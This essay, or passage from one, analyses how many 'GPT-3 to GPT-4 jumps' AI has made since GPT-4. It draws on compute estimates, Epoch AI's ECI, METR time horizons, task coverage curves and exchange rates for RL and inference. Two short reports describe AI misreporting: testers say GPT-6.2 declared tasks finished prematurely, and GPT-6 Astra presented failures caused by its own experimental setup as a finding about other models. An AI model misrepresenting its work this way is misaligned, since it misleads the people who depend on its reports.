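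Uncertainty about algorithms also affects the size of the jump. Barnett's 3 OOMs for GPT-3 to GPT-4 include only about 1 from algorithms. A forecaster who believes in tenfold algorithmic gains a year should also apply them to the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That makes the jump 4.8 OOMs rather than 3, and GPT-5 is then only 0.6 of a jump.

The next table applies each rate to both periods. The assumed growth in physical compute is 2 OOMs between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and 0.7 OOMs per year afterward.

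| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to November 2026 | Jumps since GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 2.8 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 4.8 OOMs | 6.3 OOMs | 1.3 |
| 50 times | 6.7 OOMs | 8.8 OOMs | 1.3 |

The answer is always 1.3. This looks reassuringly robust, but it follows from the assumption of steady growth. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the number of jumps is just the time that has passed divided by the time the first jump took: 3.7 years divided by 2.8. The forecaster has counted years and relabelled them. To learn anything more, someone would have to measure algorithmic progress separately before and after GPT-4, and the existing estimates are far too wide for that. (Keeping the jump at 3 OOMs while varying the later rate gives 1.2, 2.1 or 2.9 jumps, but those figures combine two different views about algorithms.)

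Effective compute also depends partly on benchmarks, because it can't be measured directly from a training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers the efficiency of algorithms from benchmark scores. If a model scores higher than expected for its compute, the surplus counts as algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute, so by this reasoning its methods were about seven times more efficient. A forecaster who cites effective compute to confirm a benchmark gain is therefore partly counting the same scores twice.

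### Gains on benchmarks

If the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 impressed people because of what GPT-4 could do, it makes sense to measure ability directly. Epoch AI tried this when GPT-5 came out by comparing the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Giving all three models the same tests doesn't work, because most tests on which GPT-3 scored well enough to be informative were too easy by 2025. OpenAI's o3 already had 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and its o4-mini had 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, so GPT-5 had little room to improve. GPT-3 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this ceiling within one to three years, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 2.4 years apart.

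So Epoch AI used different tests for each step, choosing ones that people in AI cited widely at the time and that the older model had struggled with. For the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, these included GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and practice versions of the AIME competition. It then compared the gains in percentage points and found "dramatic improvements" in both steps. That fits the time horizon, which grew fairly evenly over the same two steps.

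This is decent evidence that GPT-5 was about as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3, but the method has weaknesses, most of which Epoch AI points out itself:

- Choosing tests that the older model found hard almost guarantees a large gain. A test on which neither model made progress would be unlikely to become widely cited.
- Percentage points are not equal. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.
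- There were no scores on the newer tests for GPT-4 as first released. Epoch AI used a version from June 2023 for two of them and one from April 2024 for the practice AIME. Those versions came later, so the true gain was probably larger.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

The ECI is Epoch AI's more systematic answer to the problem. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as:

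*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21, so scores around 50% rise faster with capability on ARC-AGI.

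| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and model C scores 60% on a hard one, and they have no test in common. Model B scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts B 18 points above A and C 18 points above B, so C is 36 points above A.

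The real index does this with many models and 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together, and produces a range of plausible values for each. GPT-4's ECI is 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the ECI is a useful check on the definitions that do.

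Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the scale's reference points are arbitrary. Epoch AI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but it could just as well have chosen 0 and 1. A gain of ten points, half the distance between those two models, should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The scale also accounts for some percentage points being harder to gain than others. On any one benchmark, going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as many ECI points as going from 50% to 55%.

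To count jumps in ECI points, a forecaster needs to know how many points separate GPT-3 from GPT-4. The standard index begins in 2023 and leaves out GPT-3, but a forecaster can roughly estimate the gap from time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is 5.2 doublings, or 26 points. The same conversion gives 23 points for the 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, close to the 24 that the ECI shows. So a jump is about 24 to 26 points.

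By that measure, AI has advanced nearly two jumps since GPT-4. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 points in November 2026, 48 more than GPT-4.

The benchmark definition also has problems. Developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Scores also change as new data come in. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but by late October Mantell and Stewart had it at 166. A single number also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra led the overall index, it set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A forecaster who cares mainly about the automation of AI research might give the software score more weight and see a smaller jump.

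Benchmarks can also fail to measure what users notice. Keverenge reports that, despite GPT-6.2's impressive results, early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon. OpenAI thought some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements.

### Which earlier model is the baseline?

GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a jump like GPT-4's. *GPT-5*, a newsletter post from just after the release, describes a consensus among experienced testers that the model was an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no progress in mathematical work. But Epoch AI compared the models and found a leap about as large as the previous one.

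Both assessments can be right because they use different baselines. The testers had been using OpenAI's o3 for months, while Epoch AI measured from GPT-4.

| New model | Baseline | Time between them | ECI gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 2.4 years | 24 points |
| GPT-5 | o3-pro | 2 months | 2.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 | 13 months | 16 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 months | 4 points |

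When developers release models more often, each release contains a smaller share of the same progress, so small gains between releases don't mean that progress was slow. GPT-5 came out 58 days after o3-pro and scored 2.5 points higher, a rate of about 16 points a year. It scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, a rate of ten points a year. The 2.5-point difference is within the margin of error, so the higher rate doesn't prove that progress sped up.

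Forecasters can miss a jump if they expect it to come from a single release. From GPT-4 until August 2026, no new record holder on the ECI beat the previous one by more than seven points. Someone looking for a release that was as big a step as GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have counted zero jumps while the best score rose by 36 points.

The baseline is only part of the explanation, because forecasters also took their unit from an unusually abrupt release. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than its immediate predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version). It then led the index for about a year, and according to Epoch AI, no model since has led for much more than three months.

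A forecaster can avoid the problem by fixing the baseline and adding up the gains since then, but that still leaves out improvements in cost. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and, Rojas reports, did so at less than a third of the cost. A price cut can matter more to employers than a few points of ability, but it doesn't count toward a jump under any of the four definitions.

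### The count since GPT-4

Suppose a forecaster decided in March 2023 that transformative AI was two jumps away. Both jumps have happened if we count by version number, and they very nearly have if we count by the ECI. If we count by the compute of the largest known training run, not even one jump is complete.

The ECI is probably closest to what such a forecaster meant, since the difference they felt between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was one of ability. A forecaster who starts from a compute requirement, as Barnett did, has to keep using effective compute and accept that its growth since 2023 is mostly extrapolated.

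| Definition | Size of one jump | Change from March 2023 to November 2026 | Jumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version number | one whole number | GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 | 2 |
| Raw compute, largest known run | 100 times | 12 to 62 times (estimate, from Grok 4) | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Raw compute, assuming fivefold growth a year | 100 times | about 370 times (extrapolation) | 1.3 |
| Effective compute, same rate of algorithmic progress throughout | 2.8 to 6.7 OOMs (estimate) | 3.7 to 8.8 OOMs (extrapolation) | 1.3 |
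| Effective compute, jump fixed at 3 OOMs | 3 OOMs (estimate) | 3.7 to 8.8 OOMs (extrapolation) | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| Benchmarks (ECI) | 24 to 26 points (estimate) | about 48 points | 1.8 to 2 |

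## Does every jump bring AI equally closer to doing all human tasks?

By the ECI, AI has advanced nearly two jumps since GPT-4, but a forecaster can't infer from that alone how much of the distance to transformative AI those jumps covered. If the end point is the automation of remote jobs, a natural measure of the distance is task coverage, the share of a stated set of human work tasks that AI can do as well as a competent person. Anyone who says that two more jumps will be enough is assuming, explicitly or not, some curve that links ability to task coverage.

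### Three curves that fit the same history

Take an invented example in which the last jump raised coverage from 20% to 40% of remote work tasks, and the target is 99%.

If the curve is a straight line, every jump adds 20 percentage points, and three more jumps finish the work.

On an S-curve, coverage (the share of tasks AI can do) rises slowly at first, fastest around the middle, and slowly again near the end. In the usual version, each jump multiplies the odds (coverage divided by the share of tasks AI can't do) by the same factor. The jump from 20% to 40% coverage raised the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. The next jump raises the odds to 1.78, or 64% coverage.

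On a curve with a long tail of hard tasks, each jump removes the same fraction of the remaining tasks. The last jump removed a quarter of them, cutting the remainder from 80% to 60% of all tasks, so the next one leaves 45%.

| Jumps from now | Straight line | S-curve | Long tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% | 66% |
| 3 | 100% | 93% | 75% |
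| 5 | 100% | 99% | 86% |
| Jumps needed for 99% | 3 | 5.1 | 14.2 |

At 2.8 years per jump, the three curves put the target about eight, 14 or 40 years away. The last two estimates differ by as much as Cotra's and Erdil's medians for remote jobs. After one more jump, the curves are still within nine percentage points of each other, so even good measurements would hardly distinguish them. They differ mostly in how many jumps the last few tasks take. If 90% coverage were enough, the target would be 2.5, 2.7 or 6.2 jumps away.

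The Remote Labor Index measures something close to coverage. It tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) reports a best score of 15.8%, up from 2.5% less than a year earlier. Some of that gain came from better software around the models, including a second agent that criticizes the first one's work.

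Bringing the index to 99% would take about three more improvements like that on an S-curve, six on a straight line and 30 on a curve with a long tail. The S-curve requires the fewest this time because, from a low starting point, its steepest part is still ahead.

### Do longer tasks get steadily harder?

A forecaster could draw the curve with more confidence if tasks could be ranked by how hard they are for AI. The time horizon ranks them by how long they take a person. METR's current version has 228 software tasks, the longest of which take about 30 hours. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks. GPT-4 completes about half of the tasks that take a person four minutes, so its 50% horizon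 is four minutes, however long the model takes.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a formula to the successes and failures:

*log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)*

The number *a* is the model's ability, and *b* determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂(human time) equals *a / b*. If *b* is 0.6, for example, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. The formula assumes that every doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty.

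Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(human time) with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can bend to fit the data but never goes down. The fitted curve is mostly close to a straight line, but it is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

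To check that the new curve was better, the two statisticians fitted it to four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and used it to predict results on the rest. They repeated this until they had predicted every family. Both versions of their curve beat the straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which belong to GPT-4's generation. For the strongest AI models, the two methods give nearly the same results.

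Where difficulty barely changes with task length, a small gain in ability lets AI do tasks of many different lengths, so coverage rises steeply. A forecaster who saw this and expected the next tenfold increase to come as easily would have been too optimistic.

The re-analysis doesn't undermine METR's chart as a record of ability. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities without converting them to minutes, and after they stretched the scale to match METR's, the points were almost identical. So the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may well be similar improvements in ability, but it is less certain that GPT-5 could handle tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4 could.

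There is almost no evidence for tasks longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for these tasks, and the curve could become flat or steep again.

They also assume that the tasks represent real work, but horizons can be much shorter outside software. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If each jump lengthens horizons 36-fold, computer use trails software by a little more than one jump. Computer-use horizons have also doubled roughly twice a year, about the same rate as in software, so the lag is around three years.

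On the Remote Labor Index, how long a project takes a person doesn't predict whether AI models will succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, and the models did as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. For mixed remote work, then, forecasters can't use a longer time horizon to predict which tasks AI will cover next.

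### How far is it from a median professional to the best?

Another approach, which Greenblatt takes in his essay for Redwood Research, compares AI with the range of ability among people. He uses standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out a group is. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of colleagues, and someone two SDs above it is better than 98%.

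Greenblatt estimates that ten times more effective compute raises an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run, each 1.25 times faster. He says 1.2 sounds too precise and his real view is "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

His main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 did better by these amounts:

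| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| SAT (college admission) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus | 1.9 SDs |

The average is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt puts the gap in effective compute between the two models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. OpenAI's early reasoning models fit this range too. The steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each brought about ten times more compute and a gain of about one SD in competitive programming and in the AIME mathematics contest.

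Two analogies suggest faster progress. Comparing human brain size with IQ gives 2 to 6 SDs per OOM, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, gives 2 to 4. Greenblatt puts much less weight on the brain comparison than on the record of language models, though it raises his estimate somewhat.

Those figures are enough to estimate the distance from a median professional to the best one. The ranks below are Greenblatt's, for a profession of two million people.

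| SDs above the median | Rank | OOMs from the median, at 1.2 SDs per OOM | OOMs from the median, at 1 SD per OOM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 300,000 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 63 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 5 | the best | 4.2 | 5 |

The whole distance is 4.2 to 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 1.4 to 1.7 of Barnett's 3-OOM jumps. Greenblatt thinks effective compute has been growing about 15-fold (1.2 OOMs) a year. At that rate, covering the distance would take around four years.

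Equal improvements in this table let AI overtake very different numbers of people. Going from the median to 1 SD above it means overtaking about 700,000 professionals, while going from 4 to 5 SDs above it means overtaking about 60. The share of people that AI outperforms therefore follows an S-curve. In the steep middle of the curve, one jump of 3 OOMs adds at least 3 SDs, enough to take an AI system from worse than 93% of a profession to better than 93% of it. After that jump, an employer that had seen little use for the system might have little need for most applicants.

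This is probably too simple. Exam candidates aren't a sample of any profession, and Greenblatt calls his mixing of the two populations messy. He also suspects that the SD model overestimates the speed of progress near the top of the human range. In his alternative model, each OOM improves an AI system's rank 20-fold, so climbing from the top quarter of the profession to first place takes 4.4 OOMs instead of 3.6.

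A larger difficulty is that he expects AI's strengths to be distributed very differently from a person's. A human lawyer who is better than 93% of lawyers is probably at least adequate at every ordinary part of the job. An AI system with the same average could be far better than anyone at some parts and hopeless at an essential one.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI looked for such gaps by giving AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements that Epoch AI would expect an employee to meet, and a model's score is the percentage it meets. At 100%, Epoch AI would be happy to let the model take over.

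In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. The next month, Epoch AI graded six models by hand, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the ECI and so are the same number of jumps beyond GPT-4 by the benchmark definition. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's score rose 17 points with its update and OpenAI's did not change, although both companies' models had risen on the ECI.

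A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be meeting the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do, so the experiment would have to be redone.

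Because one bad mistake can spoil a whole task, steady improvement can have sudden effects. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. The chance that it meets all ten rises like this:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, so the exact numbers mean little. But coverage can stay near zero for a long time while the underlying scores improve, and then rise quickly. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that step.

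Ho's earlier experiment in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a reason to expect a long tail as well. In February 2026 he tried three of his own tasks on the AI agents of the time, and all three attempts failed. He then guessed when an agent would have an even chance of succeeding:

- late 2027 for building an interactive website for a complex economic model, which he thought would take a person several days
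- mid-2028 for copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes him about two hours
- late 2028 or early 2029 for analyzing data and writing a publishable article about it, with two rounds of comments from staff

Ho expected AI to automate the two-hour chore later than the programming project. He also didn't expect to lose his job when all three tasks were automated, because his work would shift to whatever AI still couldn't do. For example, if AI learned to prepare better questions for a podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A list of tasks made today can easily omit those later obstacles. Ho thinks people who reduce a job to one activity, and then predict when AI will master it, will usually expect automation too early.

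METR has found a similar weakness in tasks that depend on judgment. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). RL has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, and it works best when a computer can check the answer. No computer can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

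### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

The largest reported gap between benchmarks and real work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam compares the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. He uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds four times out of five.

Naam estimates from ECI scores that the best model on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on tasks like METR's. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. Part of the difference arises because neither company had measured the best model. When Naam compares like with like, the benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

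At 36-fold per jump, the gap equals about one jump. If the gap is stable, real work stays one jump behind the benchmarks, each jump still brings the same progress, and a forecaster only needs to add about three years. If the gap is widening, each jump on the benchmarks brings less progress than the one before, so the count is unreliable. Naam argues that it is widening because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied, but four months at one company is weak evidence for a trend.

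The internal results are also very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Compared with the 12-minute horizon, these figures suggest that success falls rather slowly with task length, from 80% to 46% for tasks ten to 20 times longer. Many failures must have a cause other than length, as on the Remote Labor Index.

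Naam lists three objections to his own comparison. One is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. His benchmark horizons are converted from that index, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that published data. Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, and Naam complains that it made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

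The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, which could matter a lot at the 80% level. If no one can meet 15% of the requests in a company's records, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon at any length. METR's tasks avoid most of this problem because people have usually completed them.

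Internal records could also understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and there are signs that they do. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes agents that take on increasingly complex tasks and succeed more often. The post also announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 12-minute horizon if the intern needs clear instructions and sometimes fails. Most of a researcher's work doesn't come with clear instructions, and people at OpenAI still choose what to research and judge the results.

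### Could AI learn many tasks at once?

All of these tests measure what AI can do now, which may be a poor guide to the rest of the curve. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but thinks it fails for tasks AI can't do at all, because the trend so far contains no information about them.

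His evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write down the rules in advance. Later systems learned from data without such rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. Missing from it were answering questions, reading comprehension, programming, mathematics and making images, the abilities people talked about most by 2025.

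Erdil sees the same mistake in economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu began with the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that amounts to better language models, but he expects AI to do many tasks outside the 20% within ten years.

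For those tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers already have that much compute, but they lack an algorithm that learns as well. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI research had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, a gap of 15 to 19 orders of magnitude. Erdil assumes that the right algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each order of magnitude in between. He expects total compute to grow by three orders of magnitude by 2030, which gives about a 20% chance of finding it by then. He halves that figure to allow for doubt about the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

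The 45th power is a physical limit rather than an estimate of what evolution needed, so the 20% is very rough. But if Erdil is right about the kind of process involved, coverage of the hardest tasks could stay near zero through several jumps and then rise suddenly. Ho's list and Epoch AI's test would not show in advance that this rise was coming.

Many tasks may depend on the same missing skill, possibly computer use. Agents that tried to publish Ho's article failed because they lacked this skill, and the Center for AI Safety gives the same explanation for the failure of an AI judge it built to replace human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. The judge rated the newest models two to three times too highly, partly because it couldn't open a design file and notice that an attractive picture didn't match the 3D model. An AI system that could operate professional software reliably might improve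 at architecture, video and engineering tasks at the same time.

The ability to manage long projects could have an even wider effect. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that very long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project splits more easily, and a project that takes years of work nearly always has to be split. If an AI system could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some copies could manage longer projects by dividing the work among other copies. In the extreme case, the system could make progress on projects of any size. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty curve would then be flat from 80 hours onward, and coverage of long projects would rise all at once.

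Cotra thinks dividing long projects into shorter tasks probably won't fully work. People benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that no written plan captures, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Even then, the AI system would need to master only the two-month task of dividing the project. That task is about four times as long as an 80-hour one, so mastering it would take less than half a jump at 36-fold per jump, provided that tasks of that length get harder at the usual rate.

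## Can gains from different methods be added into one count?

A forecaster who counts jumps in training compute has to decide how to treat improvements from other sources. This mattered less up to GPT-4, when most progress came from bigger pretraining runs and better algorithms. Since then, developers have added reinforcement learning and inference scaling. They have also given models tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, to look up facts and check their work.

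A single release usually combines several of these methods. *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model that Cursor made by applying 20 times more RL to the same pretrained model as before. The new version also reasons before it answers, for longer on hard problems, and can summarize its progress and continue when it runs out of space. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that for the next version, Cursor gave an open model, Kimi K2.5, extra pretraining focused on code, then applied RL in a close imitation of Cursor's own software. A benchmark score for the finished model doesn't show how much each step contributed.

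### Converting reasoning into pretraining compute

The usual way to put a new method on the same scale as pretraining is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match the method's benefit. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated it in 2025 for the first reasoning models. They asked, for example, how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to score as well as o1, which OpenAI probably developed from it. Their procedure has four steps:

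1. Collect the training compute and benchmark scores of ordinary models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the compute.
3. Find the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Divide that by the compute of the ordinary model behind the reasoning model.

Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute triples the odds of a correct answer on some benchmark. An ordinary model scores 50%, which is odds of 1, and its reasoning version scores 75%, which is odds of 3. The ordinary model would have needed ten times the pretraining compute to match that score, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If a full jump is a hundredfold increase in compute, this gain is half a jump on a logarithmic scale.

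Now suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The same improvement from 50% to 75% then takes 2.7 OOMs of pretraining, equivalent to a compute gain of about 500 times. An improvement from another method therefore seems to be worth more on a benchmark that responds less to pretraining.

On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Ho and Berg found that o1 at its high setting had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. The gains on the hardest MATH problems and on Mock AIME were around 10. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, gave estimates from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones, so on these benchmarks developers got half a jump with little extra training.

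Reasoning helped much less on other benchmarks. It barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photo, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Even where reasoning clearly helped, the size of the gain varied. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg point out that most benchmarks consist of easily checked problems, which suit RL best, so a forecaster who averages over benchmarks will probably overestimate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

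The estimates are also rough for technical reasons. There are few data points, and outsiders can't be sure which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on (o3 may come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o). The fitted curve doesn't account for the better algorithms in later GPT models, so it overstates the effect of compute and probably understates the gain from reasoning.

Because users can switch off extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg could separate the effect of the new training from the effect of longer thinking. They found that each contributed roughly a factor of three. But even with extended thinking off, the model writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the apparent benefit of training may come from longer answers.

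### Toby Ord's exchange rates

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord plotted Epoch AI's data on the same two Claude models against the length of their answers. At equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from using about 30 times more text. Ord then calculated how much inference or RL compute it takes to match one GPT-sized jump in pretraining.

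The first part of the conversion comes from two charts that OpenAI released with o1. In one, 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as much. RL therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy about as much as 10,000 times more RL compute.

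To link inference to pretraining, Ord relied on two earlier estimates, one from board game experiments (Jones, 2021) and one by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). Both suggest that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude (OOMs) as inference, it takes six OOMs of RL to match 100 times more training.

| Method | Growth worth one jump | OOMs |
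| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 100 times | 2 |
| Inference | 1,000 times | 3 |
| RL | 1,000,000 times | 6 |

If *P*, *I* and *R* are the OOMs by which a developer increases pretraining, inference and RL, a forecaster can add them like this:

*jumps = P / 2 + I / 3 + R / 6*

Ord checked the RL rate against OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3. A chart from its launch shows accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. That is 15.5 points per OOM, compared with 16.5 on the earlier chart. o3 also had about ten times as much RL as o1 and reached the same scores with a third as much reasoning text. This closely fits the rule that one OOM of RL is worth half an OOM of inference, or a factor of 3.2.

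GPT-5 needs about a third as much text as o3 on two other benchmarks. Ord notes that another tenfold increase in RL compute would explain this, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-5, so the comparison can't confirm the rate.

### Why RL was cheap only at first

RL was worthwhile even at a million times more compute per jump, because developers started with so little of it. Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

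Each row of the next table has ten times as much RL as the row above and the same amount of pretraining. At Ord's rate, each tenfold increase in RL counts as a sixth of a jump.

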